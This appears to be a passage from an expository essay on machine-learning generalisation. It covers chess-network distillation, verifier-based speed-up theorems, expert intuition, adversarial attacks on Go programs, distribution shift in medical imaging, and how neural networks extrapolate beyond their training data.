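The transformer was about 27 times faster than its teacher and 412 Elo points weaker, which implies an expected score of about 9% against the teacher. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but then doubling its size added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether an even larger network would close the gap.

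Labelling took about 766 million seconds and the transformer saves 1.47 seconds per move, so it has to play roughly 522 million moves, or 13 million games of 40 moves each, to make up for the labelling time alone. That is close to the number of positions in the training data, because the teacher takes about as long to label a position as to choose a move in it. Copying a slow teacher therefore saves time overall only if the copy handles more cases than the teacher labelled. The transformer is also a weaker player than its teacher, and Leela with search is much stronger than the transformer at twice the time per move. Ruoss and colleagues were testing whether a network could approximate search, and they say that their models are too slow to be practical chess engines.

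### Unfamiliar chess positions

In Chess960, the pieces on each player's back row start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless. Search works the same way from any starting position, but the ordinary games used to train a network contain few positions like these. When Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest transformer against other programs in Chess960, its rating was 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess.

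Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) examined such failures more closely in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a transformer of 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly, without a list of legal moves. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a player promotes a pawn, such as those with three white queens. They then tested the network on positions of that kind, on Chess960 starting positions, and on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights.

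| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network still followed the rules of movement almost everywhere, but its choice of moves often got worse. In some rows, the agreement figures exaggerate the decline because an opening position, unlike most puzzles, has several good moves, and a player who picks a different good one counts as disagreeing.

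Testing on whole games avoids this problem. In standard chess against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six, between levels 2 and 3. In Chess960 it came fifth, between levels 0 and 1. It came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, although it won about a fifth of its games.

On Lichess, however, its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so they play worse in Chess960 too. The researchers could not control who played against the network, so this is a guess. If it is right, a model can look robust to a change because the change weakens its opponents just as much.

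### Past experience as saved time

Choosing a chess move means picking from a short list. The tasks in Achille and Soatto's theory have far too many possible answers to list, but each task comes with a verifier, a quick way to check an answer, such as a set of tests for a program.

They build on a result by Solomonoff and the computer scientist Leonid Levin about a universal solver, which has no knowledge of the task. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving a program of $\ell$ bits a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the time, and stops when some program's output passes the check. Let $A$ be the best program for the task, $\ell(A)$ its length in bits, and $T_A(x)$ the time it needs for problem $x$. Apart from the overhead of running one program inside another, the universal solver's time satisfies

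$$T_U(x) \le 2^{\ell(A)}\, T_A(x).$$

The factor $2^{\ell(A)}$ is the same for every problem, but it can be enormous. It is about a billion for a 30-bit program and about $10^{301}$ for a 1,000-bit program.

Learning reduces this factor. A solver that has seen many related tasks can give short codes to the routines that solved them, so that programs built from those routines come earlier in its search. Shortening the right program's code by 20 bits makes the search about a million times faster.

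Achille and Soatto prove that the greatest possible speed-up from a training set $D$ satisfies

$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) = I(h:D),$$

where $h$ is the solution and $I(h:D)$ is the algorithmic information that it shares with the data. This is the length of the shortest program that produces $h$ from nothing, minus the length of the shortest program that produces $h$ with the help of $D$. If the first is 100 bits long and the second 60, the data can speed up the search by a factor of up to $2^{40}$, or about a trillion.

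One example is finding the largest zero of $x^3 + 5x^2 - 74x + 120$. A solver that knows the rational root theorem can infer that any whole-number zero must divide 120. That leaves 32 candidates, counting negative ones, and trying them soon gives 2 and then 5, the largest zero. A solver without the theorem could find the same answer but would have to try more numbers.

A second theorem limits the speed-up according to the complexity of the process that generates the data and the tasks. If the shortest program for that process is $K$ bits long, the speed-up is at most a factor of $2^K$. For example, the cellular automaton's rule is eight bits long, so a solver that knew only the general form of such rules could try all 256. Past data can therefore speed it up by a factor of at most 256.

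Achille and Soatto therefore conclude that a solver with a verifier should retain as much information from its training data as it can, contrary to a common reading of Occam's razor. In ordinary induction, simpler models are safer because a model that keeps too much detail about its training set may mistake accidents of the sample for regularities. When a verifier checks the answers, useless memories may slow the solver down, but they cannot make it accept a wrong answer. A fact that didn't matter for any training task may also shorten the search on a later one. Achille and Soatto also conclude that such a solver gains most when the source of its data is complex.

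To predict how the speed-up grows with more data, they assume that two stretches of text, each $n$ tokens long, share information in proportion to $n^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. For a solution whose reasoning takes $T$ tokens, they derive

$$\log(\text{speed-up}) = T^\beta - \beta\,\frac{T}{n^{1-\beta}}.$$

With $T = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 1/2$, the right-hand side is 95 after a million tokens of training and 99.5 after a hundred million, and it never exceeds 100.

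These theorems all describe the best possible use of the data. No computer can calculate the length of the shortest program in general, and the theorems don't guarantee that training a network comes close to the ideal. The restriction to tasks with a verifier also excludes many ordinary decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, because no program can check on the day of the application whether the borrower will default. In such cases a misleading memory can produce a wrong answer, and the usual argument for simplicity still applies.

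### When fast judgement deserves trust

People also make fast decisions from long experience, and psychologists have long disagreed about how good those decisions are. Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman had spent much of their careers studying expert intuition, Klein its successes and Kahneman its errors. They compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed.

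Some evidence favours the experts. By one estimate, chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which let them identify a good move without calculating every possibility. Fire crew commanders usually thought of only one course of action, imagined how it would unfold, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. But in almost all of the roughly 20 studies that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, simple statistical formulas made better predictions than human judges, who were mostly clinical psychologists.

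Kahneman and Klein explain the difference with two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick and clear feedback. *19 Expertise*, a summary of their argument, contrasts chess and poker with the stock market, where prices should already reflect any public information that could predict them. A regular environment can still be uncertain. For example, a good poker player loses many hands but wins more often than a bad one.

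The first condition applies to models largely unchanged. If the facts on a loan application had no stable relation to default, neither a loan officer nor a network could learn to predict default from them. Models have an advantage on the second condition because they can practise on far more cases than any person. They also apply what they have learned consistently. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, a researcher fitted a simple formula to the past diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. The formula almost always diagnosed new patients more accurately than the clinician it imitated, because the clinician weighed the same evidence inconsistently. A distilled model can therefore outperform its teacher when many of the teacher's errors are random.

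However, many examples don't guarantee that a model has had the chance to learn. The bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records contain little about the kinds of applicant it has always refused. Confidence is also an unreliable sign of accuracy. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments barely predicted how candidates performed there. A model's probabilities have a related weakness. Training fits them to the frequencies in past data, so the coin model from the previous section would still predict 90% heads after someone swapped the coin.

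### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The board game Go satisfies both conditions about as well as any task could, because its rules are fixed and every game ends with a clear result. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, still had a serious weakness after practising against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an adversary, a program trained solely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but otherwise it played like any other player. It won almost every game, even when KataGo used enough search to play far better than any human. Yet amateurs could beat the adversary. It won by getting KataGo to leave a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture, a mistake that people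 easily avoid. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several of the best Go programs.

More search helped KataGo only a little. When it examined about 4,000 positions per move, it lost nearly every game, and at ten million positions per move it still lost nearly three-quarters of them. This is probably because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network wrongly rates a doomed group as safe, the search will repeat the error until it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

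In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added the first to its training by starting some practice games from positions with ring-shaped groups. The improved KataGo never lost to the original opponent. But after the researchers trained that opponent further against it, the opponent again won about nine games in ten, using a slight variation on the same trick. A later version of KataGo, with still more of this practice, lost more than half its games to a new opponent, even when using a large amount of search.

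For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but not the last one, which won about 40% of its games even against a large amount of search. Extra search helped more against a separately trained attacker, which won about 80% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only a few percent at 4,096.

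The third defence was to use a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make KataGo misjudge large groups. The researchers trained a transformer to play at the level of top professionals, but it also lost to ring-shaped attacks.

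Tseng and colleagues think that self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions. If they are right, KataGo did not meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition, because its very long practice left out these positions. But the defended programs had practised against ring-shaped groups and still failed on variations that people find no harder than the original, so they had learned something narrower than the general idea that a human player picks up.

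These win rates measure how often KataGo loses to an opponent that looks for its mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary games. The difference between deliberate attacks and ordinary use matters to a bank when applicants discover which answers to its model's questions improve their chances.

### Computing more at decision time

A system can amortise only part of its computation, using a trained network for quick judgements and then computing further on the case at hand. Search is the oldest way to do this. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero took 65 times as long per move with search as with its policy network alone, but its rating was 693 Elo points higher, which gives it an expected score of 98% against the faster version.

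How a program uses its time can matter as much as how long it takes. Leela was 440 points stronger with search than when its value network evaluated every legal move one by one, though both took the same time per move. Stockfish was 224 points stronger when it could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves than when it had 50 milliseconds for each. In both cases the stronger version could concentrate on promising moves.

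Language models can compute more by writing intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Each additional token requires another pass through the network, so longer traces take more computation. Achille and Soatto treat a trace simply as computation, setting aside whether it really follows the rules it states. They measure the computation needed to solve a problem by dividing the length of an attempt by its chance of success. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts when it stops after 1,000 tokens, it needs 50,000 tokens on average to find a solution. If it succeeds in half of its attempts when it can write 10,000 tokens, it needs only 20,000 on average, so allowing longer traces reduces the total computation.

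If even 1% of attempts never finish, a solver that lets every attempt run to its end has an infinite average time, whereas one that abandons long attempts and starts again loses very little. Achille and Soatto therefore recommend dividing time among several attempts. They also warn that a rising score on test problems can reflect more computation rather than better use of past experience, because brute force eventually succeeds on any task with a verifier. They propose measuring success per unit of computation instead.

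In test-time training, engineers go further and adjust some of the model's parameters for each case before it answers. For an ARC puzzle, they can train it briefly on the example pairs. This brings back some of the per-decision computation that amortisation was meant to remove. All these methods increase $c_{\text{fast}}$ in the break-even formula. If extra computation raised the cost of each answer from the bank's model from one cent to \$5, the model would need 2,500 applications to pay for itself instead of 2,001. That could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough mistakes.

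The benefit of the extra computation depends on how well the system can recognise a good answer. A proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so more attempts can only help. The example pairs of an ARC puzzle are a weaker check, since a program can reproduce all of them and still give the wrong final grid. For a loan application, more computation may extract more from the facts on the form, but it cannot reveal whether the borrower will lose their job next year.

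## What counts as outside the training distribution

How much to trust a model's quick answer depends partly on whether the new case comes from the same distribution as the training examples. A case can fall outside that distribution in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The input $x$ is the image, and the output $y$ is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 otherwise. The distribution of cases splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

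$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

The first split consists of how often each image occurs and the chance of pneumonia given that image. The second consists of how common pneumonia is and what images of sick and healthy patients look like.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)$ | Older patients arrive, but any given image means what it meant before |
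| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ | An epidemic makes pneumonia more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$ | Possibly $p(x)$ | Doctors adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, so the same image gets a different label |

Label shift also alters $p(y\mid x)$, but predictably. Suppose a shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 47% chance of having it. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 40%, that chance rises to 84%. Anyone who knows the new share can calculate this without new labelled images, whereas nobody can calculate the effect of a new definition from the old data.

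Real changes often mix these kinds. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) took a model trained on X-rays from Maryland and tested it on X-rays from Spain. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Compared with Maryland, the AUC in Spain was higher for pneumonia (0.83, up from 0.73) but lower for infiltration, a vaguer term for an abnormality in the lung (0.60, down from 0.73). Label shift alone cannot explain this, because the AUC does not depend on how common a condition is. The images or the labels must also have differed, and Cohen and colleagues point to disagreement about the labels.

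### Four ways for a case to be new

Covariate shift may only change how often familiar inputs occur, or it may introduce inputs outside the support of the training distribution, where $p_{\text{train}}(x)=0$. If all the training patients were between 18 and 80, a 95-year-old patient is outside that range. A combination of features can also be new even if each feature is familiar. For example, another dataset might include children and people with pacemakers, but no child with a pacemaker.

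A problem can also fall outside the training distribution by needing more steps than any training example. *Model Successor Functions* (Chang and Bisk, 2025) considers problems that repeat one step $N$ times, such as counting objects or following nested brackets. Any finite training set has a largest $N$, but problems in use have no such limit, so a model will probably face larger ones. A larger $N$ doesn't always mean a longer input. In a Sudoku puzzle, $N$ can be the number of empty cells, while the grid stays the same size. Chang and Bisk compare generalizing to larger $N$ with how children learn to count. Children learn the first few numbers separately, then notice that adding one object always leads to the next number.

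Finally, the mechanism may have changed. If a new virus causes a shadow that used to indicate a bacterial infection, an image could match a training image exactly and still need a different diagnosis. A program that compares new inputs with training inputs cannot detect this change, although it can flag the 95-year-old patient.

### When only the mix changes

The mildest shift changes only the proportions of familiar groups. Suppose the hospital's model is right for 95% of adults and 70% of children. If 90% of patients are adults, its overall accuracy is $0.9\times 95 + 0.1\times 70 = 92.5\%$. At a clinic with equal numbers of adults and children, its overall accuracy falls to 82.5%, although its accuracy within each group is unchanged.

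The hospital can predict this drop without labels from the clinic. Under covariate shift, the average loss on new cases equals a weighted average over the training distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\,\ell],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

Each adult gets a weight of $0.5/0.9\approx 0.56$ and each child a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$. Among 1,000 held-out patients from the hospital, the model is wrong on 45 of the 900 adults and 30 of the 100 children. The weighted errors total $25+150=175$, or 17.5%, which matches the clinic's error rate. The hospital can also use these weights in training, so that a model that can't fit both groups well fits children better than it would without them. The weights may have less effect on a network flexible enough to fit each group separately.

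Reweighting makes the estimate noisier because the estimate then relies heavily on a few examples. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 360 for the 1,000 weighted patients. If only 1% of the hospital's patients were children, it would give about 40. For label shift, the weight is $p_{\text{test}}(y)/p_{\text{train}}(y)$, which would be 4 for each pneumonia patient in the epidemic.

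If a fifth of the clinic's patients belong to a group with no training examples, $p_{\text{train}}$ is zero for them and the ratio is undefined. With the rest split equally between adults and children, overall accuracy could be from 66% to 86%, depending on how the model does on that group. Weights also cannot correct a change in the relation between images and labels, because they multiply losses computed from the old labels. If the clinic uses a stricter definition of pneumonia, reweighting still trains the model on the old definition, with more emphasis on patients like the clinic's.

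### A bound with a term nobody can check

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, allow the relation between inputs and labels to change as well. They call the training distribution the source, $S$, and the new one the target, $T$. Let $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on each, and let $H$ be the set of candidate classifiers. Then, for every $h$ in $H$,

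$$\epsilon_T(h)\le \epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda .$$

The first term on the right is the error on the source, which a held-out test measures. The second compares how often two candidate classifiers disagree with each other:

$$\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)=\sup_{h,h'\in H}\left|\Pr_S[h\ne h']-\Pr_T[h\ne h']\right|.$$

If some pair in $H$ disagrees on 2% of source images and 30% of target images, this term is at least 0.28. In principle it can be estimated from images alone, because finding out whether two classifiers disagree does not require the right answer. With finite samples, the bound includes a further allowance for sampling error. The last term is

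$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\left[\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_T(h)\right],$$

the combined error of the one candidate $h^*$ that does best on both distributions together.

The bound comes from adding three inequalities. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. That disagreement rate is at most $\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}$ higher than the rate on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_S(h^*)$. For example, if the source error is 5%, the divergence term is 10 points and $\lambda$ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

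No amount of unlabelled data can show how large $\lambda$ is. Imagine two targets whose images are distributed exactly like the source's. The first has the same labelling rule as the source, and the second has every label reversed. The first two terms of the bound are identical for both targets. But on the second target, a classifier with source error $\epsilon$ has target error $1-\epsilon$, so the two errors sum to 1 for every classifier and $\lambda=1$. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate $\lambda$ accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier.

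Their experiment used the task of judging whether an Amazon review is positive, for which $\lambda$ was probably small. Words of praise mean much the same for clothes as for kitchenware, so one classifier could do well on both. To estimate the divergence, the researchers trained a classifier to tell reviews of one type of product from reviews of another. The easier the two types were to tell apart, the more errors a sentiment classifier made when trained on one and tested on the other. However, the bound was too loose to predict the error rates, and the distance term alone was well above 1/2 for books and DVDs.

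The bound suggests training a network so that its internal representations of source and target inputs look alike. This reduces the second term but can increase $\lambda$, for instance by matching images on their backgrounds instead of on the objects that determine the labels. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives this kind of mismatch as the reason several classical methods did poorly on benchmarks with shortcuts. Some of the methods in its comparison did worse than ordinary training.

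### Does "interpolation" explain success?

People often say that models interpolate well and extrapolate badly. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested this with a geometric definition, in which a model interpolates when a new point falls inside the convex hull of the dataset and extrapolates when it falls outside. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the dataset's points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

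When data has many dimensions, almost every new point falls outside the hull of the training points. Suppose 1,000 training points each have 1,000 independent coordinates. A new point has only a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the training range on any one coordinate, but about an 86% chance of doing so on at least one. Any such point is outside the hull, and so are many of the rest. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball, the hull contains almost every new point only if the dataset has more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ points. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion. A standard photograph from ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image classifiers, has 150,528 dimensions.

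Balestriero and colleagues conclude that today's successful models are already extrapolating, so interpolation in this sense cannot explain their success. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made the related point that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when the test data are i.i.d. The standard guarantee from learning theory therefore covers many cases outside the hull. A point inside the hull can also be very different from the training data. The average of a child's X-ray and an adult's lies inside the hull, but it is a blur of two rib cages that no patient could produce.

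The hull fails as a definition even in the representation a network has learned, which is arguably a better place to measure distance because the network does not work with raw pixels throughout. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with a network that turns each image into 512 numbers. When they picked 10 of those numbers at random, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that the hull test is useless once the dimensions outnumber the examples, because the hull then lies in a flat slice of the space where new points almost never fall.

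But the objection is stronger when it concerns distance instead of membership. A point can be outside the hull and still be close to it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that all test images lie outside the training hull, but only to a "significant yet limited" extent. Distance to the nearest training example can also predict accuracy. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match web images with their captions and classifies an image by choosing the best-fitting description. They measured similarity in a CLIP model's learned representation. CLIP correctly classified 35% of sketches whose nearest training image was fairly dissimilar, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy in the training data.

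A learned distance depends on which differences the model has learned to represent, so it is still not an independent check on novelty. If the hospital's model has learned to ignore bones, it will place an X-ray with an unfamiliar bone disease close to ordinary ones. Any distance between inputs, learned or not, also fails to detect changes in their correct labels.

### Can broad enough data leave nothing outside?

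If models fail on cases unlike their training data, one solution is to collect data broad enough to cover every important case. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes the researcher Olawale Salaudeen describing a trend of assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use. He disagrees with that assumption, but serious evidence supported it.

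*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on ordinary test images and on shifted ones, including satellite photographs and wildlife pictures. Models that were more accurate on the ordinary images also tended to be more accurate on the shifted ones, across different designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. This suggested that developers could improve accuracy on shifted images by improving it on ordinary ones. However, a strong correlation doesn't mean that the two accuracies are equal, and the correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for images of tissue samples.

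OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million images, seemed to lose much less accuracy than ImageNet models when tested on sketches instead of photographs. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a model trained on ImageNet with about 68% accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to classify only about 14% of sketches correctly. CLIP scored 63% on the photographs and 42% on the sketches. But its training data might have contained the test sketches or very similar images. The researchers tested this with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, by removing 8.3 million images that were more similar to the test sketches than anything in ImageNet was. A CLIP model trained on the rest still scored 45% on sketches, compared with 50% for one trained on everything, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's success.

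A year later, some of the same researchers found that the first study's pruned dataset still contained at least 11 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or unclear cases, and used most of these labels to train classifiers that could sort the whole collection. When they trained CLIP on 57 million photographs with almost no renditions among them, it correctly classified 17.8% of rendition test images. Replacing 16 million of the photographs with renditions raised this to 42.1% and lowered accuracy on photographs by about one point. Models trained with almost no renditions reached around 40% of the usual accuracy on most rendition tests, whether the training set had 4 million images or 57 million.

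Together, the two studies suggest a more limited role for broad training data. Removing the closest sketches did little harm while many other drawings remained, perhaps because CLIP could combine what it had learned about dogs from photographs with what it had learned about drawings from sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this explanation in 2023 but did not settle it. Removing the whole style did much more harm, although the model still learned something about drawings from photographs alone. Broad data can also make up for missing local examples, as when a learned weather model forecasts a storm that is new to one region but resembles storms elsewhere. Collecting broader data therefore helps, but it gives little reason to expect good results on a style or kind of case that the data still lack.

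Whether data can include everything important depends on how many rare kinds of case there are. Suppose a million rare kinds each make up one case in a hundred million, together making up 1% of all cases. A training set of ten million examples would miss about 90% of these kinds, and about 0.9% of future cases would be of a kind it lacked. With a hundred million examples, that share would still be about 0.4%. A billion examples would cover nearly all of these kinds, but not kinds that are rarer still. More data of the same lengths would not cover unbounded $N$, and data of any size can become wrong when the mechanism changes.

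Ilya Sutskever, who has suggested that good prediction requires understanding, said in 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. If he is right, people need examples of far fewer situations than models do, and collecting more data compensates for the models' weakness without removing it. His remark is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, and a fair comparison would have to account for everything a person has seen since birth.

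### Recent measurements

Some recent evidence still favours ordinary training on broad data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, which Salaudeen co-wrote, reports that such training often achieves the best accuracy on popular tests of distribution shift. It also reports that accuracy on the line, the correlation between accuracy inside and outside the training distribution, still holds on most leading datasets. The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues also followed the rules in nearly all puzzles with promoted pieces, although its training data had no such positions.

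The same benchmark paper argues, however, that the tests are at fault, because most of them do not include shifts that make a shortcut harmful. Accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets the paper's conditions for exposing a model's reliance on shortcuts. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) likewise notes that researchers who measured covariate and concept shift in earlier datasets found only a narrow range. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy labels and irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy have lower accuracy after a shift.

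An average can also hide such a reversal. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for groups of examples on which the models that scored higher on the ordinary test scored lower. In some test sets, such a group made up more than half of the examples. The researchers trained thousands of models and looked for the examples that the most accurate ones got wrong, according to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. With chest X-rays, models that were better overall were worse for patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or conditions of the lining around the lungs (the pleura). A search like this could turn up some reversals by chance, but the researchers report that the examples in each group have something meaningful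 in common.

General-purpose models in 2025 still had these weaknesses despite being trained on web data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions about images in which a misleading correlation points to the wrong answer, and the best vision-language model it tested got 37.9% right. The questions were deliberately difficult, so this score does not measure the error rate in ordinary use, and newer models may do better.

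Outsiders have more trouble telling whether today's most capable models extrapolate, because developers rarely disclose the training data in enough detail to show which cases are new. The CLIP experiments were possible because LAION is public and the researchers could afford to retrain the model without renditions. Outsiders cannot do the same with a frontier model. If it solves an unusual problem, it may have extrapolated, or its training data may have included thousands of similar problems. A failure might reflect a general weakness or only a gap in the data that the developer will fill for the next version.

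Researchers can rule out exact copies in the training data by writing new test questions after a model's training ends, but the data may still contain other examples of the same kind. In the CLIP experiment, such examples accounted for more than half of the accuracy on renditions.

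## How a fitted function continues past its data

A trained model gives an answer even for a new kind of case, because it is a function defined for every possible input. The training data determine its values only for nearby inputs. Further away, its answers depend on the kind of function the engineers chose and on how the training procedure set its parameters. In some settings, researchers can predict how the function will continue.

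### A patchwork of straight pieces

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $z$, and applies a fixed function called the activation. A common activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs $\max(0,z)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a network with one input and one layer of these units, each unit is zero on one side of a breakpoint and follows a straight line on the other. Adding the units together gives a chain of straight pieces. With more inputs, the breakpoints become boundaries between regions, and the network is linear within each region. Extra layers create more regions, but the network is still linear within each one.

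For example, this small network approximates $x^2$ between 0 and 4:

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)+2\max(0,x-1)+2\max(0,x-2)+2\max(0,x-3).$$

The network matches $x^2$ exactly at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its error between those points is at most 0.25. Its four pieces have slopes of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The last breakpoint is at 3, so the slope stays at 7 after that and the network predicts 58 at $x=10$ instead of 100. With 40 pieces, the largest error between 0 and 4 falls to 0.0025, but the prediction at 10 rises only to 63.4. The slope of $x^2$ at 4 is 8, so even a nearly perfect fit continues roughly along the line $8x-16$. It predicts about 64 at $x=10$, and about 784 instead of 10,000 at $x=100$.

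A trained network could also have breakpoints beyond the data, where no example determines their position. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that this usually makes little difference. They consider moving away from the origin in a direction $v$, so that the input is $tv$ for larger and larger $t$. For a ReLU network with two layers, trained with squared error, they prove that

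$$\frac{f((t+h)v)-f(tv)}{h}\to\beta_v \quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where $h$ is any positive step and $\beta_v$ is a constant slope for that direction. The difference from this slope shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$. Any ReLU network must become linear eventually, because it has finitely many pieces, but the theorem also describes how soon this happens. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, however, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

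Networks with other activations continue differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks to $x^2$ between −3 and 3. A network of sigmoid units, which flatten out in both directions, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, kept growing on both sides. Each GELU unit flattens out in only one direction, and some units in the network rose to the left while others rose to the right. At $x=200$ the network predicted about 1,100, but the correct value is 40,000. All three types of network fitted $x^2$ almost exactly within the training range.

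More data from the same range does not solve the problem, because it gives no information about what happens outside that range. When Rocha and colleagues increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error of a 12-unit ReLU network within the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The network used only slightly more breakpoints, 12 instead of 10, so most of the improvement came from placing them better.

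### Drift towards a constant

Many deep networks for images and text behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, the predictions often drifted towards a single constant. This constant was close to the best answer available to a model that cannot see the input at all,

$$c^*=\arg\min_c \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(c,y_i).$$

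For a squared-error loss, $c^*$ is the average training label. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, so the bank's model would predict the overall default rate for every applicant.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. They measured how unusual a set of test inputs was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant that the classifier could not tell the two apart, and 1 meant that it separated them perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the predictions came to the constant. Some networks also predicted their own uncertainty, which rose as the inputs became more unusual, so the drift is not just every output shrinking towards zero.

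This happens because the weights in a trained network respond mainly to patterns that are common in the training data. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of these weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. An unfamiliar input matches the patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated what their networks would output if the signal in a late layer were zero, and the result was close to $c^*$.

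They also found exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger signals than ordinary images, and predictions further from the constant. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its predictions drifted towards the constant if the photographs were blurred, but not if they were speckled with noise. It gave higher ages for the speckled faces, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. The test on Amazon reviews may also exaggerate the effect, because the researchers' shifted data included only reviews that the network had misclassified. Its predictions for those reviews would probably be less confident even without a shift.

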